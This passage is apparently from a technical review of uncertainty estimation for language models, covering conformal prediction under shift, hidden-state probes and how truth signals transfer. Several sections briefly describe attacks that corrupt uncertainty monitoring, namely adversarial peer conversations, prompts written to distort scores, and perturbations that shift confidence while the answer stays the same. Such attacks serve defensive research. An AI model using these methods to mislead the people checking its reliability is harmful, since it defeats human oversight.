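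*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for this by weighting each calibration question by how common such questions are in use divided by how common they are in the calibration data. Here a law question gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and a geography question gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 90% of the total weight. The total weight includes the new question's own weight, which is placed at an infinite score because its true score is unknown. This restores 90% coverage if law questions have the same spread of scores in use as in the calibration data, and geography questions do too.

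Real prompts don't come with two neat labels, and nobody can directly estimate how common a given text is. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each prompt into 384 numbers, using a small model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the calibration prompts from a batch of prompts from the new subject. If the classifier gives a calibration prompt probability p of coming from the new batch, the prompt's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p). The method needs no answers from the new subject and sets a single threshold for the whole batch.

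A new prompt unlike anything in the calibration data can have a weight so large that the set includes every answer. Lin and colleagues replace that weight with the largest weight of any calibration question. The sets still widen when few calibration questions are relevant, as measured by the effective number of questions:

n_eff = (∑wᵢ)² / ∑wᵢ²

When n_eff falls below nine at a 10% error rate, the set includes every answer, just as it does with eight ordinary calibration questions.

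Lin and colleagues calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, with a coverage target of 90%, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and 16 open models. With the standard method, every model's coverage fell well below the target on some pairs, and several models missed it on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and left fewer pairs far below the target, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger.

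They argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most on the pairs where it had been lowest. I don't find this convincing by itself, because loosening every threshold by the same amount would also help most where coverage was low. A pair already at 98% has little room to improve. Comparing its sets with standard sets of the same average size would be a better test.

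The theory also promises less than 90%. The bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ∑ E[πᵢ TVᵢ]

where πᵢ is calibration question i's share of the total weight, and TVᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of scores changes when that question and the new one trade places. The sum is zero under exchangeability. Otherwise its size is unknown without answers from the new subject, and anyone who had enough of those could simply calibrate on them.

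A stronger result is possible when only the proportions change, as in the example of geography and law. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the calibration data contain every group that will appear in use, but in unknown proportions. A classifier estimates the probability λₖ that a new input belongs to group k, and the threshold is the smallest q for which

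∑ λₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here nₖ is the number of calibration inputs from group k, and mₖ(q) is the number of those inputs that score q or less. Wang and colleagues prove that coverage reaches the target if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated on every mixture of groups that occurs.

The coverage figures come from image classifiers. Across 100 random mixtures of 26 groups, with a target of 90%, one network's coverage averaged 90.5% under the standard method, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between mixtures. The adaptive method averaged 91.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The averages are almost the same, so the adaptive method's benefit is that fewer mixtures end up far from the target. When the group proportions changed less, the standard deviations were 1.1 points for the standard method and 0.4 for the adaptive one, so there was less room for improvement.

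For language models, Wang and colleagues used a version that needs no group labels and instead weights calibration questions by their similarity to the new question. They tested it on Llama-3-8B's answers to mixtures of trivia and school mathematics, setting a threshold meant to flag a chosen share of the wrong answers. The share flagged varied less between mixtures than under the standard method. However, they offer no proof for this version, and the two kinds of question in their test are very easy to tell apart.

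### When the same question gets a different score

All these repairs assume that similar questions keep similar scores. Hu and Su tested a case where this fails, when language models read each other's answers before giving their own. They calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while each model answered alone. When they then added an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer to the same kind of questions, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. Coverage stayed above 93% when the other participants gave mixed answers or all answered correctly.

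The fall is more striking because the shared threshold was so low that it kept any option with a probability of at least 0.04%. It was this low because three of the models gave many right answers almost no probability even when they answered alone. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90% while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did little better, at 63%.

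Reweighting by input cannot repair this. The questions are as common under pressure as they were in calibration, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. The probability the model gives to the right answer has changed, but the weights do not take that into account. Treating the conversation as part of the input would make this a change of input, but the calibration data contain no such conversations to give extra weight to. Hu and Su add that an attacker who writes the conversation can change it in response to the defender's estimates, which leaves no fixed distribution to reweight towards.

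Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90.0%, but the defender must know in advance which questions will come with pressure. It also increased the average prediction set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. As a result, a system that acts only when the set contains one answer, and otherwise asks a person, would act less often. Such a system acted by itself on 44.6% of questions when there was no pressure, but on only 3.6% after this calibration. Without this calibration, when pressure turned a right answer into a wrong one, the system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of cases, and in 71.4% when it relied on Qwen2.5-32B alone.

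Average coverage can hide a large drop in coverage on some questions. When Hu and Su applied pressure only to the tenth of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, which someone monitoring the system might attribute to chance.

A change in how a company runs its model can do as much harm as pressure from other models. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept each trained model and its questions the same and varied only the temperature and the quantization (rounding the model's weights to fewer bits to save memory). They calibrated eight small models under each of 12 combinations of settings, then used them with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, coverage averaged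 90.2% when the calibration settings matched those used afterward and 63.9% when they didn't. With the worst calibration settings for each model, it averaged 50.8%. Coverage fell less on three other benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the average fell from 91.2% to 82.7%.

In the question about Messi, changing the temperature alone can do this. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The answers stay in the same order, but Paris Saint-Germain rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and Inter Miami falls from 0.35 to 0.28. If the set keeps only answers with a probability of at least 0.30, it now excludes Inter Miami, the right answer.

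Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem alone. Their averages don't establish this, because one setting is fixed during use but both still vary during calibration. Either way, the problem is easier to fix than the one caused by social pressure, because an operator who controls the settings can recalibrate whenever they change. If the settings are unknown, the operator can use the loosest threshold from any of them, which restored coverage in nearly every case but again made the sets larger.

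### Which scores hold up without a guarantee?

Most uncertainty scores for language models come with no guarantee, but a system that uses one still needs a threshold for flagging answers. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. They tested 19 scores with Llama-3-8B and, with GPT-4o-mini, the 16 that don't need access to a model's internals. For each score, they chose thresholds on 500 questions to catch a target share r* of the wrong answers, then measured the share r caught on 1,000 test questions. The threshold error is the average of |r* − r| over all targets from 0 to 1. Always flagging everything, or nothing, would give an error of 0.5.

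The table gives the errors for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds chosen on TriviaQA itself, on Natural Questions, or on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity (spread of sampled answers) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| MARS (token probabilities weighted by importance) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
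| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SAPLMA (classifier on hidden states) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With thresholds set on the same benchmark, almost all the scores did well. With thresholds set on mathematics, P(True) missed its target by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Bakman and colleagues single out eccentricity, semantic entropy and MARS as the scores that held up. Their errors stayed below 0.09 for both models, including when thresholds from trivia were applied to mathematics. A variant of eccentricity also stayed just under 0.10. The simple average of token log-probabilities peaked at 0.103, so I don't think its exclusion from the list matters much. SAPLMA's result is more worrying, because its thresholds carried over badly between trivia and mathematics even though its training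 data included examples from both.

A useful score must have a low threshold error and also rank answers well. A low threshold error is not enough on its own, and neither is a low ECE. Even random numbers would have a threshold error near zero, because their distribution is the same on every benchmark. There is some evidence that semantic entropy meets both requirements, since it ranked answers well in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

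Bakman and colleagues also checked how well the scores rank answers when the prompt changes. Typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference for most scores. Prompts written to distort the scores made the rankings considerably worse, though less so for scores based on agreement between sampled answers. Rankings were also worse for long answers.

Combining scores helped somewhat. Bakman and colleagues measured ranking on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the best single score reached 0.77, and a plain average of all the scores, after rescaling on 100 questions, reached 0.83. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the same average reached only 0.62, against 0.72 for the best single score. A weighted combination was fitted on 100 questions with known answers. After the individual scores were calibrated, it matched or beat the best single score for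 all four pairs of model and benchmark, with gains of at most 0.04. This supports the idea that scores which disagree may catch different errors.

### Stable answers with unstable scores

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can change a language model's uncertainty scores without changing its top answer. A stable answer therefore doesn't imply a stable uncertainty estimate. The temperature example shows the same thing without an attacker, since the prediction set changes while the top answer stays the same. The reverse happens in the example of Balfour's successor, where the model's answer changes with the wording but its semantic entropy stays at zero.

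Researchers testing robustness need to record both the answer and the uncertainty score for each question, before and after the input changes, because checking only one will miss changes in the other. They also need to know the correct answers, because a score that stays the same when a right answer becomes wrong doesn't reflect the new error.

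## Can uncertainty be read from a model's hidden states?

A semantic entropy threshold chosen on one benchmark works fairly well on others, but the method needs several answers to every question. A probe needs only one, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. Only a model's developer and people who run models with published weights can use a probe, because it requires access to those hidden states.

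### Training on the model's own disagreement

An *accuracy probe* learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues' *semantic entropy probe* is the same kind of probe, but it is trained to predict whether the model's answers would disagree in meaning if it answered the question ten times.

To collect the training data, researchers first have the model answer a question greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token. They then sample ten more answers to the same question at a temperature of 1 and compute the semantic entropy of those ten. Kossen and colleagues did this for 2,000 questions with short answers and 1,000 with full-sentence answers.

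A threshold then turns each entropy into a label, "high" or "low". The best threshold minimizes the total squared distance between the values and their group's mean. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. A threshold between 0.80 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.56, and the next best gives 1.18, so the first three questions count as low. The researcher then fits the probe to these labels using logistic regression, the usual method.

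Labelling entropy only as high or low loses some detail. The sotorasib example, with an entropy of 0.80, would be labelled low even though three of its ten answers disagree with the majority. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. Their answers have only two possible meanings, so their entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and even a model that guesses at random would be labelled low. Kossen and colleagues also tried splitting the questions into equal halves and using graded labels, but neither worked better.

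The probe's training labels come entirely from the model's own samples, so training needs no correct answers and can use any list of questions, including one that another model wrote. The compute-heavy sampling happens only during training, when 2,000 questions require 22,000 sampled answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the probe adds about 4,000 multiplications to the roughly 7 billion that the model already performs per token.

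Like semantic entropy, the probe is not designed to catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness. The paper argues that the score is low because the model confidently repeats misconceptions. This is plausible, although using only five samples per question and a fairly low temperature (0.7) would also have hidden some disagreement.

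### Against accuracy probes and full sampling

Kossen and colleagues tested five models on trivia, search queries, questions about Wikipedia passages, and biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset. The probes predicted the high and low entropy labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues suspected that the highest scores came partly from a shortcut, because Llama-2-7B's scores on BioASQ were very high even in early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy, so a probe can score well just by recognising the format.

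Detecting wrong answers is the more useful test, and the two kinds of probe did about equally well at it on new questions from the training task. The average AUROC of semantic entropy probes was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher than that of accuracy probes, depending on the model and the length of its answers. That is a good result for semantic entropy probes, since their training doesn't use the correct answers. On tasks outside the training data, they scored higher than accuracy probes in every case, by 0.022 to 0.105. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, which takes more computation.

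Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. An accuracy probe that has learned to recognise easy subjects rather than correct answers would fail on a task with other subjects. The question format could also contribute to the entropy probe's lead, which was particularly large on BioASQ. A probe that predicts low entropy for yes-or-no questions there would also tend to pick questions that are easy to get right by luck.

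To check whether the probe relied on shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. This is encouraging, but adding a passage also makes the prompt longer and changes its form. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would show whether the probe was responding to the information or to the presence of a passage.

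*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method beyond simple question answering. It uses the same kind of thresholded labels to look for uncertainty in the hidden states of a model that searches the web before it answers.

### Before the first token

A probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that such probes predicted semantic entropy almost as well as probes that used a hidden state from the end of the answer. A system could therefore decline a question, or send it elsewhere, before generating any tokens.

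At this point the hidden state depends only on the prompt, so the probe might just detect that a question is hard. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed*, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states of questions it went on to answer correctly and, separately, of those it got wrong. Their probe scores a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. For comparison, they trained classifiers on numerical representations of the question's text from a separate model, which contain no information about how the tested model processes the question.

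One of the text classifiers did slightly better than the probe on trivia, the task used for training, so a good score on trivia is no evidence that a model has access to its own chances of success. Questions about cities and birth years provide stronger evidence, because the probe beat the best competitor on them by 0.05 to 0.22. No method predicted success on school mathematics well. The probe also needed little data, and worked as well with 2,560 training questions as with 48,540.

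*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a simpler control, prompt length, on programming tasks. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so it has some predictive value but explains only part of the probe's performance.

Prediction is harder when the model reasons at length before answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe reached only 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its high reasoning setting. A small neural network given the same hidden states reached 0.76, so they contained some predictive information that did not lie along a single direction.

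### The mean-shift result

The opposite conclusion comes from Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They argue that one direction carries most of the signal and that elaborate probes are unnecessary. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks that supply both true and false answers, which the models read but did not write. If μ₁ is the average hidden state for false answers and μ₀ the average for true ones, the mean-shift direction is

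δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each answer by its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated designs beat it. A two-layer neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression on every combination of model and benchmark.

The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is large. Hidden states also vary for reasons unrelated to truth, and δ points partly along those variations. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by using the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how hidden states vary within each group. With a cautious estimate of Σ, it scored 0.920 and closed about 73% of the gap. The signal does look like a difference between averages, but a good probe must also account for the variation within each group.

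Lee and colleagues' most striking number is the score after they removed δ from every hidden state, which was 0.499, or chance. They take this as confirmation that the direction is necessary. It is much weaker evidence than it looks. If u is δ scaled to length 1, removal replaces h with h − (h·u)u, and the difference between the group averages becomes

δ − (δ·u)u = 0

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from hidden states, proves that a linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups' average hidden states differ. This holds for all the usual convex losses, including the one that logistic regression minimises. For any property, such as whether a question mentions football, removing the difference in averages would therefore leave a linear probe no better than a constant guess.

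*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a non-linear classifier may still recover the property, and that equal averages do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose four false answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3 while every true answer scores 0. Both groups average zero, but a random false answer scores higher than a random true one three times in four. Logistic regression's training objective does not favor such a score, though, so a result near chance was still to be expected. A non-linear classifier trained on what remains after removal would be a more informative test.

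### What near-perfect scores can show

Lee and colleagues' benchmarks use a paired-example design. Each question comes with a true and a false answer, the model reads each one, and the probe has to tell them apart. Because each question appears with both labels, the probe can't infer the label from the question's difficulty. Lee and colleagues also checked whether simpler features could explain the probe's results. Answer length gave an AUROC of at most 0.610, and a score based on how improbable the model found the text averaged 0.533.

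But hidden states that separate true from false answers supplied to a model may not do so for answers the model generates, because its own mistakes are answers to which it assigned enough probability to generate them. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA questions. A probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the mean-shift direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to the paired setting, so the 0.952 result is not the rate at which probes catch hallucinations in use.

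*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports even higher scores. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on supplied answers, using three models with weights rounded to 4 bits, while sampling methods never exceeded 0.541. That comparison can't rank the two approaches, because the sampling methods use only the question. They give its true and false answers essentially the same score, and ties give an AUROC of 0.5. Aiersilan also attributes the low scores to the design of the test.

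The perfect scores come from an artificial benchmark about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The benchmark has 400 items, but Aiersilan describes only 78 facts with one true and one false statement for each, or 156 statements in all. Facts must therefore recur, and a random split will put some of them in both the training and the test data, so a probe could do well by remembering them.

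On HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers come from GPT-style models, the probes scored at least 0.997. A much cruder measure, how widely attention is spread in the network's first layer, scored 0.866 to 0.941 on the same data. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating when the supplied evidence supports the answer. But the first layer does very little processing, so a surface difference between true and false answers, such as length or wording, could also explain the result. If so, the probes' scores could depend on that difference too.

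Testing a probe on held-out questions can show that it has learned more than the individual training examples, provided that the training and test sets share no facts. But both sets have the same source, format and labelling rules, so the probe could score well by detecting a pattern specific to the benchmark instead of truth or uncertainty.

### Adding trainable prompt embeddings

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested probes on answers that the models wrote themselves. Their method inserts a few extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, among those that represent the prompt's tokens. Training adjusts these vectors together with the probe's weights, while the language model stays fixed. With five extra vectors and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the method trains 5 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 1 = 24,577 numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's parameters.

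On new questions from the training benchmark, the method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on TriviaQA with Qwen3-32B, from 0.755 to 0.868. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on medical exam questions, where both probes were close to chance. A version that ran before the model had produced an answer also beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine cases, even though the ordinary probe had access to the finished answer. Neither method generalized well to a benchmark left out of training.

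Some of the new method's gain may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh used the default penalty on large weights for their ordinary probes. On Lee and colleagues' data, a penalty a thousand times stronger raised the scores of comparable probes by 0.02 to 0.03. An improvement of that size could explain the smallest gains but not the largest.

The extra vectors also make the method require more compute. An ordinary probe trains on saved hidden states, but training this one requires running the whole language model repeatedly. This took about 85 minutes on one processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on mathematics. When the method is used, the probe needs its own pass through the model, because vectors at the start of the prompt change every later hidden state. That pass still takes much less compute than generating ten samples.

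The table shows how strongly a probe's score depends on who wrote the answers.

| Probe | Answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Aiersilan | Supplied by the benchmark | 0.904–1.000 |
| Logistic regression, Lee and colleagues | Supplied by the benchmark | 0.952 (average) |
| Prompt embedding probe, Mrykhin and Malykh | Written by the model | 0.519–0.879 |
| Ordinary linear probe, Mrykhin and Malykh | Written by the model | 0.514–0.821 |

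The models and questions also differ, so where the answers came from may not explain the whole difference. The lower rows are the better guide for someone who wants to catch a model's own errors.

### Present but perhaps unused

A probe that predicts errors well is useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. It explains less about the model itself, because information must be present in the hidden states for the model to use it, as *LEACE* points out, but can be present without being used. If a linear probe fails to find the information, the model may still use it, since the network is not linear.

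Mrykhin and Malykh's results with pairs of models show that hidden states can predict an error without explaining what caused it. They used the hidden states of one model to detect errors in answers that another had written. Probes generally did best on their own model's answers, but for a given set of answers the best probe was usually the one attached to the largest model, Qwen3-32B. When that probe detects a smaller model's error, the hidden states it uses can't have caused the error, because they come from the larger model's separate evaluation of the answer. Prompt embeddings make explanation harder still, because they create hidden states that the model would not compute in normal use.

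The signal is also spread too widely for a probe to identify a mechanism. Lee and colleagues found that a probe needed only 100 randomly chosen components of a hidden state to reach an AUROC of 0.840. When they repeatedly selected the 20 most useful components on different parts of the data, only four were chosen every time. They note that a small group of components could cause hallucinations while many later ones merely reflect its activity, and a probe could use all of them equally well.

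There are hints that models use something of this kind. Certain models sometimes answer "I don't know" without being told to, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that they do this mostly on questions with low probe scores. However, a shared cause, such as the obscurity of the question, would produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by shifting Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along δ. This changed how often the model chose true answers, but they tried it on only one model and one benchmark.

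## Do internal signals of truth hold on new wording and tasks?

A probe is little use for estimating uncertainty if it works only on inputs like its training data. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes did badly on a new benchmark, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that language models have no general internal signal of truth, only separate signals for separate tasks. Others think that a general signal exists, but that probes often pick up something else that correlates with truth in the training data.

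Researchers can apply a trained probe to altered inputs without retraining it, which shows how it would perform in use. They can also train a new probe on the altered inputs, which shows whether the hidden states still separate true from false. If the model represents truth along a different direction for the altered inputs, the old probe will fail but a new one will succeed.

### Typos, word order and translation

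Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements from MMLU, TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, inverted word order and machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for each alteration, using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

To put such different alterations on one scale, they measured how unfamiliar each one made the text to the model, using perplexity:

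PPL = exp(−(1/N) ∑ ln p(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁ … u_N are the tokens of the statement. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

On simple statements in their original wording, linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True) all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues report slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True), so the probes held up somewhat better than asking the model with P(True). The slopes are hard to convert to AUROC points because they call them standardized without making the scale clear. If both variables were standardized, the slope would be a correlation and could not go below −1, but the slope for MMLU is −1.76.

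Unfamiliar text is also not the whole explanation. Translation barely changed the perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other alterations would suggest.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to its usual wording. They show that the decline was about as steep on MMLU questions the model had answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain it. But the model answered those questions in their original wording, so it may have failed to understand the altered versions. A typo in a city's name, for example, can make the city hard to identify even for a model that has stored the fact well.

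### Negated statements and larger models

Negation did not harm the non-linear probes that Haller and colleagues trained on negated statements, but it can make a probe trained without such statements fail completely. Suppose a probe detects whether a city and a country belong together. It ranks "The city of Paris is in France" above "The city of Paris is in Australia", and its AUROC on such statements is 1. "The city of Paris is not in France" also contains a matching pair, but it is false. The probe therefore ranks false negated statements above true ones, and its AUROC on them is 0.

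Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applied them unchanged to the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model (base and instruction-tuned versions) | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 and 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 and 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 and 4 |
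| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 and 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently. The pattern is some evidence for this, but 0.5 is a low threshold, and the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models differ in training as well as size.

The choice of layer may also matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements about cities. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe's AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, as in the Paris example. From the middle layers on, the probe generalized well. Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. At layer 12, Poulis and colleagues found two directions that each explained about a third of the variation related to truth, one that reverses under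 negation and one that does not. Some of the failures in smaller models may therefore come from probing too early a layer.

Haller and colleagues found the steepest decline in Llama-3.1-70B (−1.53) and the shallowest in Gemma-3-4B (−0.07). This is compatible with the earlier finding on size, because a large model can represent truth in the same way with and without a "not" and still lose the signal quickly when the text is full of typos. A shallow slope is also not always a strength, because a probe that starts with a low AUROC has little room to fall.

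### Harder questions about the same facts

Poulis and colleagues also varied difficulty while keeping the subject the same. Their easiest statements place one city in one country. Harder ones state a count for the model to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and the lists grow to five or six cities. A separate series uses sums with one, two or three operations. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and give the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

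A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained usable information that the first probe missed. One likely reason is that the two tasks need different computations, since the model can check a two-city list by looking up both cities without counting.

Probes may fail on arithmetic for another reason. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59. The model has to judge the sum as it reads it, without writing down intermediate results, and it may not have worked out the answer by the last token, in which case no probe could find it there.

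Some probes transferred very well between dissimilar tasks. A probe trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on the simpler city statements, including negated ones, at layer 25 of 32. This would be hard to explain if arithmetic and geography shared no signal.

The results also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a city statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. They acknowledge that the harder city statements are also longer, so the probes may be failing partly because of length. Monitors in deployment also have to handle changes in length.

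### Probes trained on separate tasks

In these experiments the models read statements that someone else had written. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, instead trained probes on the models' own answers, which another language model marked right or wrong. The study used three models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets, covering trivia, search queries, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred fairly well between trivia and search queries, but AUROC dropped substantially between most other pairs of tasks.

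To explain the drops, Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the pair for trivia and search queries scored above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. This fits their explanation, but it does not show that the difference in direction causes the drop.

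"Orthogonal" is also too strong a word for these results. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the main model's hidden states, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore be a weak but real similarity.

Azizian and colleagues trained sparse probes, which use only a few components of the hidden state, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different components, with less than 15% overlap for most pairs. However, Lee and colleagues found that the choice of components is unstable even within one kind of task. The overlap between tasks should therefore be compared with the overlap between two sparse probes trained on different halves of the same task.

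The probes were still somewhat useful on new tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained them on six tasks and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should accept at most 30% of wrong answers on the seventh. On average, the probes accepted 25% of the wrong answers and 56% of the right ones. A score with no information would accept both at the same rate. Results varied widely, and in the worst fifth of cases the probes accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. A stricter version reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

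Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Bao and colleagues ask whether a probe beats chance on a new task, while Azizian and colleagues ask whether it matches a probe trained on that task. A probe that scores 0.65 on a new task, when one trained on that task scores 0.85, meets only the first standard.

Bao and colleagues applied a probe trained on simple statements to 20 sampled answers per TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which makes it a useful filter, though it still accepts most wrong answers.

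### Programs in a new language or from a new benchmark

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem and judge each program with a "Yes" or "No". They trained probes to predict whether the program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict on it was right. These can differ, because a model can correctly reject a program that fails.

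Probes were trained on one programming language and tested on another (Python, C++ or Java), or trained and tested on different benchmarks. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which has competition problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks using software libraries. For verdicts, changing the language lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.761 to 0.668 on Qwen3-Coder and from 0.774 to 0.668 on gpt-oss. For programs, it lowered the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.790 on Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 on gpt-oss.

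A change of benchmark is more difficult to interpret, because one benchmark may be harder to predict than another. The table therefore compares probes for Qwen3-Coder on the same test data. The last column gives the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no trained probe.

| Predicted | Tested on | Probe trained on same benchmark | Probe trained on other benchmark | Model's own probability |
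|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Verdict right | LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
| Program right | BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Program right | LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |

Probes for verdicts fell to about chance. A probe for programs did better, and when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench it scored only 0.032 lower than a probe trained on BigCodeBench. But the model's own probability was about as good as the transferred probe, or better, in every comparison, so someone moving to a new benchmark would gain little or nothing from the probe.

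### Question difficulty as a confound

The transfer for programs is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe can do well by recognising difficult problems. Suppose nine of ten programs for an easy problem pass their tests, and one of ten for a hard problem does. A probe could give every program for the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every program for the hard one 0.1, without distinguishing between programs for the same problem. Of the 100 pairs of a passing and a failing program, the passing one scores higher in 81 and ties in 18, so the AUROC is 0.90, but among programs for the same problem it is 0.5, which is chance.

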